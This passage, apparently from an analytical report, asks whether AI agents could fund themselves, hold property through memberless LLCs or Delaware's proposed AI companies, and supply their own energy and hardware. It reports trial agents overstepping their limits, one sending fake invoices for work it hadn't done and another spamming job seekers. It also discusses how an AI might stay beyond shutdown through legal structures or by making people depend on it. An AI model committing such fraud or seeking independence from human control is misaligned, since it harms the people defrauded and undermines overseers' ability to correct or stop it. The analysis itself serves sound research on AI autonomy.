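On these figures, Opus 4.8 could barely cover its costs at the average price of $632.60, while the more capable Fable 5 could not. The last column probably overstates real costs, because the testers set the caps high enough that most projects would finish below them. But accepted projects may also be priced below average. At the median price of $200, no model in the table comes close to covering its costs unless it spends far less than its cap.

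Part of the improvement came from spending more. The leading model's spending cap rose fivefold while its success rate rose about sixfold. Using more computation at run time counts as scaling, but it raises C_inf along with revenue. The testers also improved the results by having a second agent criticise each draft, so the newer scores don't isolate the effect of larger models.

A real freelancer who failed 84 percent of projects would soon lose clients. An agent could protect its reputation by delivering only its good work, but it would need to know which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older AI models. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human experts accepted 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model was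 malformed. Anyone who opened the 3D model would have noticed, but AI judges still struggle to operate the software needed to inspect it.

The index also excludes projects that involve direct contact with clients, so no agent had to find a customer, agree on a price or deal with a complaint. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't imply that AI could automate a whole profession.

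The market for small jobs is shrinking. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of freelance platforms, reports that Upwork acknowledges AI is reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects fell 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90 percent in the first quarter, but paid 13 percent less on average. A client who can get a translation from a chatbot has little reason to hire an independent agent that uses the same chatbot. As models improve, agents can do more kinds of work, but customers can also use those models to do the work themselves.

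### Simulated shops and real ones

Models do far better in simulated businesses. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. By September 2026 the leader, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,514.70 over five runs. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026) describes CEO-Bench, a Princeton University test in which a model runs a software start-up for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million in cash. The model has to use subscriptions, complaints and cancellations to infer what 26 groups of customers want. Most models ended with less than the initial $1 million, but Fable 5 lasted the full 500 days in both its runs. The better run ended with $47 million and cost $386 in inference.

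If those profits were real, Fable 5 would easily meet the break-even condition. But a simulation supplies customers who respond to good management, while real businesses have to attract customers, some of whom are hostile. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how newspaper reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock.

Andon Labs, the start-up behind Vending-Bench, also lets agents run physical shops. Its café in Stockholm opened in April 2026 with an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and advertised for staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, partly on setup.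 Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days failed to order bread. An Andon Labs employee thought Mona lost track of earlier orders once they fell outside its context window.

Six months later the café still wasn't profitable. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of them Mona's inference cost at least as much as the café took in. The café could not break even on those days because it had no revenue left to pay for the coffee or the baristas.

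Agents have also done poorly at running online businesses, which don't need baristas. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent $350, a computer and a working phone app with 61 users. After 24 hours the app had five more users and no new revenue, and the experiment had lost $447. The agent made several sensible changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

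Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the experiment in September with seven models, giving each $300 and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and spent about $2,800 on inference. Each agent spent roughly $5.50 an hour, more than five times the MiniMax figure, although nearly all were idle most of the time. One agent sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, which the company immediately voided. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Qu and colleagues had warned that agents under pressure to earn might drift into fraud because it pays better, but the agents that tried it here earned nothing.

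### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

In the largest recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), all 15 AI-run businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The models couldn't send unsolicited messages and had to offer something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

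The businesses made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of running the models. Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little, though it sold nothing. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales but lost an average of $203 per business, largely because of advertising.

Fable 5.2 may have been closer to profit than this ranking suggests, though its eleven sales over three days are a tiny sample. Its five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they spent about $1,711. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked its ads bought something, compared with around 4 percent for a typical human-run business. At 4 percent, with the same spending per click and per sale, revenue would have been about $1,642 and the loss only $69.

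One of the five sold energy-code reports to builders. It made four sales worth $316 and lost $134, not counting inference. If additional sales had brought in the same price and added no costs, it would have needed six sales in all to cover its other spending. Covering 77 hours of inference as well would have taken seven sales at $1 an hour, or twelve at the September trial's rate of $5.50 an hour. How close the business came to breaking even therefore depends largely on its inference cost, which Andon Labs didn't publish.

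This result gives some support to a reply by Qu and colleagues to sceptics. They argue that an agent needs only one profitable niche, not general business skill, and that it doesn't have to earn all the time. The second point is stronger for software than for a shop, which pays rent while it waits for customers. An agent can stop running until an order arrives and pay for little more than storage in the meantime.

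### Customers, sponsors and speculators

An agent can meet the break-even condition with revenue that doesn't show it can support itself by trading. All 12 sales in the December trial came through search advertising, which suggests that the buyers wanted the product. Andon Labs' physical shops are harder to interpret because they attract reporters. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the company's San Francisco store beyond marketing the company. If so, the store may be worth its losses to Andon Labs, but it stays open because the company sponsors it.

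The store relies on people for more than money. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that the store's agent recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Speculation has produced much larger sums. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, became a millionaire on paper. At $1 an hour, a million dollars would run an agent for more than a century. Qu and colleagues count Truth Terminal as a partly self-sovereign agent, and note that most such agents depend on issuing meme coins, cryptocurrencies whose value comes mainly from jokes and publicity. People buy these coins hoping to sell them for more, so the income can vanish when people lose interest or a platform changes its rules. Truth Terminal is good evidence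 that an agent can become rich enough to pay for its computing, but not that an agent can do work worth more than it costs.

### Does scaling close the gap?

The evidence since April 2026 bears quite differently on the three barriers that Qu and colleagues thought scaling alone would not remove.

AI agents have become much more reliable over long tasks. Fable 5's two complete runs on CEO-Bench and METR's longer time horizons suggest that newer models can work reliably for much longer than those available in April. Better training and software contributed to this, so scaling alone doesn't explain the improvement, but developers didn't need a new kind of system to achieve it.

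The lack of an objective check on success looks harder to fix. The automated judge of freelance work was badly wrong about the newest models, and feedback from the market comes very slowly. At Fable 5.2's rate, an agent pays for about 59 clicks to get one sale it can learn from.

There is too little evidence to judge the third barrier, the instability of agents that modify themselves. OpenLife allowed some self-modification, but people repaired the failures.

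Stan (2026) reports in *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled* that cheaper tokens did not make AI cheaper for companies. If both figures cover the same period and similar models, token use must have grown about 150-fold. A self-funding agent could use fewer tokens, but the methods that make agents more capable, such as longer reasoning and repeated criticism of drafts, generally use more.

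The trials still don't justify much confidence that agents will remain unprofitable. Agents earned nothing in July and September but made 12 sales in December, although the rules and businesses differed, and one niche product came within a few sales of covering its spending. If a newer model made a profit under the December rules after inference costs, that would be good evidence against Qu and colleagues' claim. It would be weaker evidence against the broader insufficiency claim, because the agent would depend on customers instead of a sponsor and would still buy its computing from companies that people run. Its income would stop on the first day of the removal test.

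## Can an AI system own property or act without a human behind it?

An agent that met the break-even condition would still need a way to keep its earnings. As the law stands, the money belongs to whoever runs the agent, and that person or company can take it at any time. But companies can own property even though they aren't human, and some legal scholars think software could use a company to gain almost the same standing. State legislators in the US have begun to respond, most of them by trying to rule out AI personhood and a few by considering companies that AI would manage.

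### How companies and trusts own things

Legal personality, or personhood, is the capacity to have rights and duties in law. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), the law professor Shawn Bayern uses a deliberately minimal definition, under which a legal person is anything the law recognises well enough for it to make contracts, own property, sue and be sued. It doesn't have to be conscious or have constitutional rights.

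Lawyers call human beings natural persons and call companies and similar bodies juristic persons. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces the idea of a juristic person to a commentary that Pope Innocent IV wrote around 1250. A monastery had certain rights as a *persona ficta*, or fictional person, but these differed in kind from human rights because a monastery has no soul.

When a company buys a building, the company owns it rather than the shareholders, and keeps it when they sell their shares or die. A traditional trust has a similar effect, though it is not a legal person. A trustee holds the legal title and must use the property for the beneficiaries. If the trustee dies, a court can appoint another.

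Companies and trusts both rely on people. Directors or managers sign a company's contracts, and trustees sign for a trust. A registrar, usually the Secretary of State's office in a US state, records that the company exists, and courts enforce its agreements. Bayern's proposal would remove the people inside the company but leave the registrar and the courts. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), which has much looser rules than a corporation. Delaware, for instance, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons.

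### A company with no members

An LLC's owners are its members, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out how it makes decisions. In Bayern's method, a founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then adopts an operating agreement under which the company must follow a particular program's output, and transfers the program's hardware and any intellectual property to the company. Finally, the founder leaves the company, which then has no owner but still owns the software that controls it.

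The last step is contentious because an LLC without members normally dissolves. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model act under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, points out that the operating agreement can change this 90-day default. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

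The program could be as simple as an online broker of cloud storage, but it would need a lawyer on retainer because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default.

Bayern's main critic is Matthew Scherer. According to Bayern, Scherer argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that a company stops being an LLC when it loses its last member, because New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Scherer also expects courts to reject the whole scheme as absurd. Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute describes LLCs that carry on for a time without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members yet. Lawyers use such rules to create "shelf" companies, which sit unused until somebody wants one.

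Shelf companies are a weak precedent because legislators accepted only a temporary gap in ownership, before the first owner arrives, whereas Bayern needs a permanent one. Bayern's argument about what a court could do is stronger. Suppose a software-run company buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discover eight months later that software controls the company, when the house is worth $390,000. The neighbours have lost nothing, and returning the house to the seller would give the seller an undeserved gain. The state is in a better position to object, and Bayern accepts that it could still regulate, sue or dissolve the company.

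If courts required an LLC to have members, the founder could create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and withdraw from both. Or the founder could recruit 1,000 scattered members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to always vote no, which would leave at most 980 yes votes and block every change. One permissive state might be enough, because other states generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

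In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts Bayern's legal reasoning, extends it to most kinds of company in most countries, and finds the result alarming. A program in charge of one company could form others and put more programs in charge of them. US states often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they couldn't tell which ones had no human controller. LoPucki expects such companies to do best at crime, since nobody can imprison them. He wrote that most commentators believed software as sophisticated as the game-playing programs of the time could run profitable businesses. The business trials of 2026 suggest that those commentators greatly overestimated what such software could do.

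Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said that agentic AI probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches" involved, according to GovTech. Her objection doesn't address Bayern's proposal, in which a human founder does all the paperwork before leaving. Technical.ly reports that in some states an LLC can end up without a human owner by accident, if all the partners die.

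### Delaware's AI companies

Several states have changed their company law to accommodate businesses run entirely by code, as Reyes (2021) describes in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*. Delaware may go further and let an AI agent be a company's legally recognised manager. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that AI systems will do business regardless of the law, so it is better to give people who are harmed a defined company to sue. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework.

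The Delaware House of Representatives' bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would give the AI less power than the word "manager" suggests. Every artificial intelligence company, or AIC, must have exactly one member, either a human or an ordinary Delaware business entity. The member supplies the capital, receives whatever is left when the company closes, and can change the AI's training or dissolve the company at any time. If the member dies or goes bankrupt and nobody replaces them, the company dissolves, which rules out Bayern's fourth step. Under the draft, only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at its agent's direction.

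Delaware's Secretary of State could order an AIC to dissolve for conduct that harms the interests of the state or its residents. The AIC's member could appeal to the committee that oversees the programme, but not to a court. Each test could last at most 24 months, and applicants would have to swear that they can shut the agent down.

The draft bars an AIC from being a member of another AIC, but its wording doesn't stop an AIC from owning an ordinary Delaware LLC that is the member of another AIC. LoPucki feared this kind of chain, though the committee could refuse such an application.

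Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported in June that a state committee on AI had proposed the legislation. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that it was still a draft on 19 November and that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents.

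### Personhood for the AI itself

A legislature could also recognise an AI system as a person directly, rather than through a company. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but in 2020 the Parliament opposed legal personality for AI.

The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have revived the idea for advanced AI systems. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) summarises their reasoning. If AI systems could own property and make contracts, the law could hold them accountable for what they do. An agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these could give it a reason to obey the law, whether or not it is conscious. The article acknowledges that the same rights might help a misaligned AI build up wealth and power, or let companies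 escape blame for their products. It is also unclear how well a fine would deter an agent that could copy itself and leave the debt with the original.

Hoel and Aguirre think almost any rights for AI would put society on a slippery slope toward human disempowerment. They want the law to keep natural persons in control of AI systems and to require that courts be able to read AI decisions. They also argue that Delaware's plan would in practice give an AI agent corporate rights. That seems overstated for the current draft, which lets the member dismiss the agent and take the money. However, a later law could weaken those powers.

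Most legislative activity has gone against AI personhood. AI Frontiers counts bills in 12 states since 2022, with those in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee having become law by September 2026. Tennessee's is the most recent. According to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), it passed the state Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, and it excludes AI from the legal meaning of "human being", "life" and "natural person".

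The other recent measures were not on that September list of laws. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would do much the same and also prevent an AI from being anyone's spouse. Wisconsin legislators considered a similar bill. James (2026) reported in September, in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, that Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects to the claims about sentience because legal definitions of death rest on broad scientific agreement, and there is no such agreement about AI consciousness.

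Because AI systems had no legal rights to lose, the main effect of these laws is to stop judges from recognising such rights later. According to AI Frontiers, the four enacted laws don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a company. In Bayern's scheme, the LLC is the legal person and owns the property, so a ban on AI personhood might not affect the scheme.

Rising capability has clearly put the subject on legislators' agendas, but it hasn't determined their response. Delaware and Tennessee responded differently to the same technology in the same year. Legal standing also doesn't require much capability, since Bayern's method would work for a storage broker. If AI systems gain legal standing, it will be because people changed or exploited the law, which gives some support to the view that scaling alone isn't enough.

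### Permission, keys and title

An AI can do a lot of business without legal standing of its own. Personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, act on behalf of a user. When an agent buys shoes through the user's account, the user pays for and owns them. The agent's authority is delegated and ends when the user disconnects the account.

An agent that holds a cryptographic key has more control. Qu and colleagues explain that whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it, and that no bank can close the wallet. Some providers of AI models and cloud computing already accept cryptocurrency. Bayern's *Of Bitcoins and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) discusses how Bitcoin could lead to "independently wealthy software".

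But controlling a wallet doesn't give an agent legal title to what's in it. If a thief copied the key and emptied the wallet, the agent couldn't sue, and a court might decide that the coins had belonged to the developer all along. Theft is a danger because the key has to be stored somewhere, and whoever runs the computer may be able to read it. A key also doesn't help an agent own land, since ownership of land depends on a public register.

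The developer may also keep a key to an agent's wallet. Qu and colleagues describe agents that share one wallet with their developer, agents that have private wallets but pay the developer a kind of tax, and agents that keep all their money. They expect the first two arrangements to appear earlier because developers profit from them. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the agents from spending by withdrawing the funds.

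Full institutional independence requires property rights that courts will defend and that no sponsor can cancel. A company with no members would come closest, if courts accepted it. The state could dissolve it for breaking the law, as it could any company. The member of a Delaware AIC, by contrast, could close the company for any reason, so the bill's passage would be only weak evidence of AI independence. Even a memberless company would depend on the statute, which Bayern acknowledges legislators could repeal.

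### When people can't afford to switch it off

An AI might not need property or legal independence to keep running if enough people relied on it. Suppose the hospitals in a region used one AI system to schedule staff and order medicines. Its owner could still legally switch it off, but patients might die, so in practice nobody would.

Bayern gives a reason to expect courts to behave this way. By the time anyone challenged a software-run company, it might have made millions of transactions, and undoing them would hurt its customers. Judges are already reluctant to break up working businesses. A New York court called dissolution "a drastic remedy" in a dispute over an ordinary LLC.

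The easier an AI is to replace, the less independence this gives it. If the hospitals could move to another developer's model within a week, they would depend on AI in general but not on that system. Even when people can't do without a service, they may be able to change who runs it. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it kept the company going but replaced the chief executive. The hospitals' supplier could likewise retrain the model, or swap in a new one a department at a time. The system would be secure only if people couldn't alter it without losing the service, perhaps because its memory held knowledge that nobody else had. Until then, most of the bargaining power would belong to its owner, who could raise the price.

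Lawmakers can also plan for this problem. Delaware's draft would require applicants to explain in advance how they would end a test and transfer their obligations to customers.

This kind of independence is real, but it is almost the opposite of independence from human labour. The hospital system is safe because people need it, and people also run its data centre. If they all disappeared, it would lose both its customers and its technicians. Legal title would also fail the removal test, since a deed to a power station has value only while courts enforce it, and owning the station doesn't keep its turbines in repair. Machines that could mine, build and repair for themselves would not need a deed if nobody were left to dispute their possession.

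In the near term, legal standing could even increase the amount of human work that AI systems use. LoPucki describes autonomous online businesses that hire people for offline tasks, and a company that can sign contracts can hire more easily. It could also buy robots to replace those workers, but only if someone can build robots that do the work.

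## What would AI need to supply its own energy and hardware?

A company run by software could buy robots to replace its workers, but the robots would have to learn many jobs. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive map of AI's physical supply chain, divides the chain into 109 stages, which more than 100 companies carry out in 15 countries. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

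Machines already do much of the repetitive work of producing energy and hardware, but people install and maintain the equipment and decide what to do when it behaves unexpectedly. A self-sufficient AI population would have to take over these jobs, which have proved harder to automate.

### From quartz to a working data centre

The supply chain begins in mines. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles made from very pure quartz, most of which comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Other mines supply copper, tin, germanium and rare earths. Driverless trucks haul ore at some large mines, but people plan the digging, set the explosives and repair the trucks.

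Chemical plants then refine silicon, furnaces grow it into large crystals, and saws slice the crystals into wafers. Automatic controllers keep temperatures and flows steady, but people start and stop the plants, deal with leaks and replace corroded pipes. Globaia traces the neon in chip-making lasers to Ukrainian steel mills and an insulating film inside NVIDIA's processors to Brazilian sugarcane, so an AI that copied the present supply chain exactly would also need a steel industry and sugarcane farms.

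The next stage, lithography, prints circuits on the wafers. ASML's most advanced machines make the light for this by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Globaia scores the fragility of each stage from 0 to 100 and gives these machines at least 80 points: 30 as a bottleneck, 25 for having one supplier, 15 for geographic concentration and 10 for trade disputes. It then adds as many as 15 more for all the later stages that depend on them. When ASML began delivering its largest model, the press reported that assembling one took about 250 engineers six months.

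Chip factories are among the most automated workplaces, but they still need people. Overhead rails carry wafers in sealed pods, and software chooses each pod's next machine. Technicians clean and rebuild the machines, and engineers work out why a batch of chips has failed. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, expected the country's chip workforce to grow from about 345,000 to 460,000 by 2030 as new factories hired more people.

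Packaging plants join the finished processors to stacks of fast memory. Machines position the parts, but people set up the machines and investigate failures. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects a shortage of this memory to last until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, April 2026).

In a data centre, people bolt the equipment into racks, connect the cooling and replace what breaks. A single AI rack the size of a refrigerator can weigh more than a pick-up truck, and the IEA expects that by 2027 one rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that people had to intervene substantially only three times. Software kept the training going by restarting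 it on working machines, but it couldn't replace a dead processor.

At power stations, too, control systems adjust output from second to second and AI increasingly monitors transformers for signs of failure, but people rewind generators, replace turbine blades and repair lines after storms. These workers are hard to find. In the IEA's *World Energy Employment 2025*, more than half of some 700 energy companies, unions and training bodies reported critical difficulties in hiring. Energy companies also told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their largest barrier to using more AI, so further automation depends on skilled workers too.

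### The electricity that AI needs

In its annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, the IEA projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level (reported in Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). That is an average of about 114 gigawatts. The figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which starts from governments' announced policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

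Most of the new supply will need fuel as well as equipment. In the United States, natural gas is expected to provide around 60 percent of data centres' electricity by 2030, and in China, coal is expected to provide nearly half of the supply to AI data centres. Only the European Union is expected to rely mainly on renewables, which would provide about 70 percent of the supply.

According to the outlook, as reported by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. If they ran constantly, they would use 438 terawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. Developers won't build every planned project, partly because they can't get the equipment. Asianet Newsable's November report on the outlook lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and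 power equipment.

These shortages take years to fix. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a set of IEA slides, gives timelines in years for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. Gas turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the large number of proposed projects is straining planning systems and delaying permits.

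AI progress reduces the energy needed for a given task, which the IEA found had recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But reasoning, video generation and agents' work can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text, and many more people are using AI. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres therefore rose by 50 percent in 2025. As AI has become more capable, the industry has come to need more from turbine makers and grid engineers.

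This trend holds for companies competing for customers, but an AI population trying only to survive could behave differently. It could run fewer copies, avoid tasks that need a lot of computation, and use efficiency gains to get by on much less power. It would still need some power and a way to keep the supply working.

### Why a data centre with its own power station still depends on people

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection have started planning gas-fired power stations next to their data centres. The IEA expects these to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. But when it checked satellite images, only about a fifth of the US projects had begun clearing land or building.

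Leaving the grid makes an AI data centre more dependent on turbine manufacturers, because a private power station needs spare generating capacity. The station must handle a load that can repeatedly swing by more than half the data centre's rated capacity within a second, and it has no wider grid to fall back on if a turbine fails. The IEA calculates that reliable supply from on-site gas requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the demand, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generation.

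If an AI ran the station's control room without human operators, it would still depend on people to maintain the pipeline that delivers the gas. If it bought the gas field and the pipeline, it would still need someone to drill new wells and weld the pipe. Solar panels would remove the need for fuel, but the data centre would still fail once its spare parts ran out, as in Cotra's example. Each change would let the AI run longer without help, but none would let it make its own replacement parts.

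*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes decision autonomy from independence of resources in its discussion of bases on other planets. A base might have the decision autonomy to schedule months of its own work while relying on Earth for one critical component. Better planning can stretch its supplies but "cannot replace missing materials or tools". Similarly, an AI that ran a power station perfectly would have a good deal of decision autonomy but hardly any independence of resources.

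The same distinction applies to a remark by the IEA's director, Fatih Birol. w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* quotes him as saying that AI is "still an energy taker" but is also becoming an "energy maker". Birol means that demand from AI is driving work on new reactors, long-duration storage and flexible data centres. These would make AI's energy supply larger and perhaps more robust, but people would still do all the work of designing and building them.

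### How much of itself can a factory make?

Engineers studied this problem in detail in the summer of 1980, when NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought together a team to design a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath edited the report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982).

The factory would start from a seed of about 100 tons. Robots would scoop up lunar soil, and chemical plants would separate it into useful elements, largely with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines would cast parts from metal and molten rock in plaster moulds, which they could bake and reuse. A canopy of solar cells would supply power. The factory would take about a year to make a copy of itself, and both could then make more.

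The team sketched a lunar chip plant but thought it might be more practical to send electronics from Earth, and possibly bearings and precision instruments too. They called such imports "vitamin parts" because the factory would need only small amounts but couldn't make them. The team considered a material closure of 90 to 96 percent realistic, with the rest of the mass coming from Earth.

A closure of 96 percent sounds close to independence, but it isn't. If each factory has a mass M and a closure c, every copy needs imports of

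(1 − c) × M

If a factory has a mass M of 100 tons and can make 96 percent of that itself (a closure c of 0.96), each copy needs 4 tons of imports. If the number of factories doubles every year, they make 512 copies in the tenth year and need 2,048 tons of imports. Raising closure to 99 percent cuts the tenth year's imports to 512 tons, but they are back at 2,048 tons two years later, because imports grow as fast as the number of factories unless closure reaches 100 percent.

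The report also lists three practical questions about closure: whether the factory can make every kind of part, whether it can make enough of them, and whether it can make them fast enough. A factory could fail by falling short on just one of these.

In a fleet of 10,000 robots that last two years on average, about 5,000 will break each year. A factory that makes 6,000 a year can replace them and add 1,000 to the fleet. But if each robot needs an imported part, such as a motor controller, and the warehouse holds enough for 12,000 robots, production will stop after two years without further imports.

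The fleet would look healthy until then. If every working robot has the same chance of failing at any moment, the number of robots after t years of production is

N(t) = 12,000 − 2,000e^(−t/2)

which gives about 11,260 at the end of the second year. Two years after production stops, about 4,140 are left. After ten years there are fewer than 80. Anyone who judged the fleet by its growth in the first two years would have thought it self-sustaining.

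If the part could be salvaged from 80 percent of broken robots, the same stock would last much longer, almost nine years. This would give the robots more time to learn to make the part, but some parts would always be lost, so they would eventually have to make new ones.

Later work suggests that the initial equipment could be smaller, but it has not solved the problem of making chips. RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing in 2005, could print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Someone still had to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the machine. In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013), Philip Metzger and colleagues calculated that a lunar industry could reach full closure in about 20 years from as little as 12 tons of equipment landed on the Moon. It would begin with crude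 machines that relied on imports, and each generation would make a larger share of the next. The plan depends on people on Earth operating the machines remotely for a long period, until the machines can run by themselves. It also requires better robots than any that existed when Metzger proposed it.

On Earth, an AI could use the minerals, machines and scrap that people have already collected. But it would immediately face the hardest item on NASA's list, because AI needs far more advanced chips than a lunar excavator does.

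### The robots that would do the work

Most robots now in factories are arms that repeat a programmed motion. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use. Humanoid robots attract much more attention because they could, in principle, work in places built for people. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025.

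They are already quite cheap. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, launched its R1 in 2025 at $5,900, and the company 1X priced its household robot Neo at $20,000. The purchase price can be a small part of what a robot costs, though. *Physical AI* proposes judging robots by

cost per valid output = (equipment + operation + assistance + maintenance + spoiled material) / number of valid outputs

A $20,000 robot that lasts two years costs about $27 a day. If a technician who earns $60 an hour spends half an hour a day helping it, that help costs another $30 a day. Self-sufficiency would depend less on either cost than on the technician's time, which would have to fall to zero.

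Long trials in real factories are still rare. The start-up Figure reported in November 2025 that its Figure 02 robots had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 pieces of sheet metal in about 1,250 hours. The forearm failed most often. This was real industrial work, but the robots did only one task, and 1,250 hours is 52 days of round-the-clock operation.

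Hands are a particular weakness. *Physical AI* compares manufacturers' specifications for three recent robot hands, which have between 12 and 22 independently driven joints. One, the Sharpa Wave, has touch-sensitive fingertip skins rated for more than 100,000 presses at a force of 40 newtons. A robot that pressed that hard once every ten seconds, 16 hours a day, would reach 100,000 presses in about 17 days. The skins may outlast their rating, and lighter work would wear them less, but a robot workforce would still need a steady supply of replacement fingertips.

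The monograph also points out that two robots of the same model, unlike two copies of a program, aren't interchangeable. Their cameras sit at slightly different angles and their fingertips wear differently, so each needs its own calibration. Even if an AI could copy its software to a thousand robots in an afternoon, it would still have to check each body separately.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, thinks the lack of touch data is a more basic problem for robot hands than wear. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In experiments by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. Several robot companies hope to teach dexterity with videos of people working, but videos don't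 record what the fingers feel. AI learned to handle speech and images from huge collections of recordings, in formats that engineers had spent decades refining, and nobody has a comparable collection of touch data.

Part of this objection no longer applies to the newest hands. The Sharpa Wave can detect forces as small as 20 millinewtons and locate them to within a millimetre. In its standard mode, though, it reports touch only 30 times a second, after a delay of about 50 milliseconds. Its joints update 500 times a second, so they update about 25 times before a touch registers. None of the three hands can sense touch with its palm.

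Robots can do some tasks with little sense of touch. *Physical AI* describes an experiment, *Rotating without Seeing*, in which a robot learned to turn real objects in its hand using simple sensors that registered only contact or no contact. This is a good reason to doubt that robots need anything like 17,000 receptors, but it doesn't show that they could thread a cable through a crowded rack or feel a bolt starting to strip.

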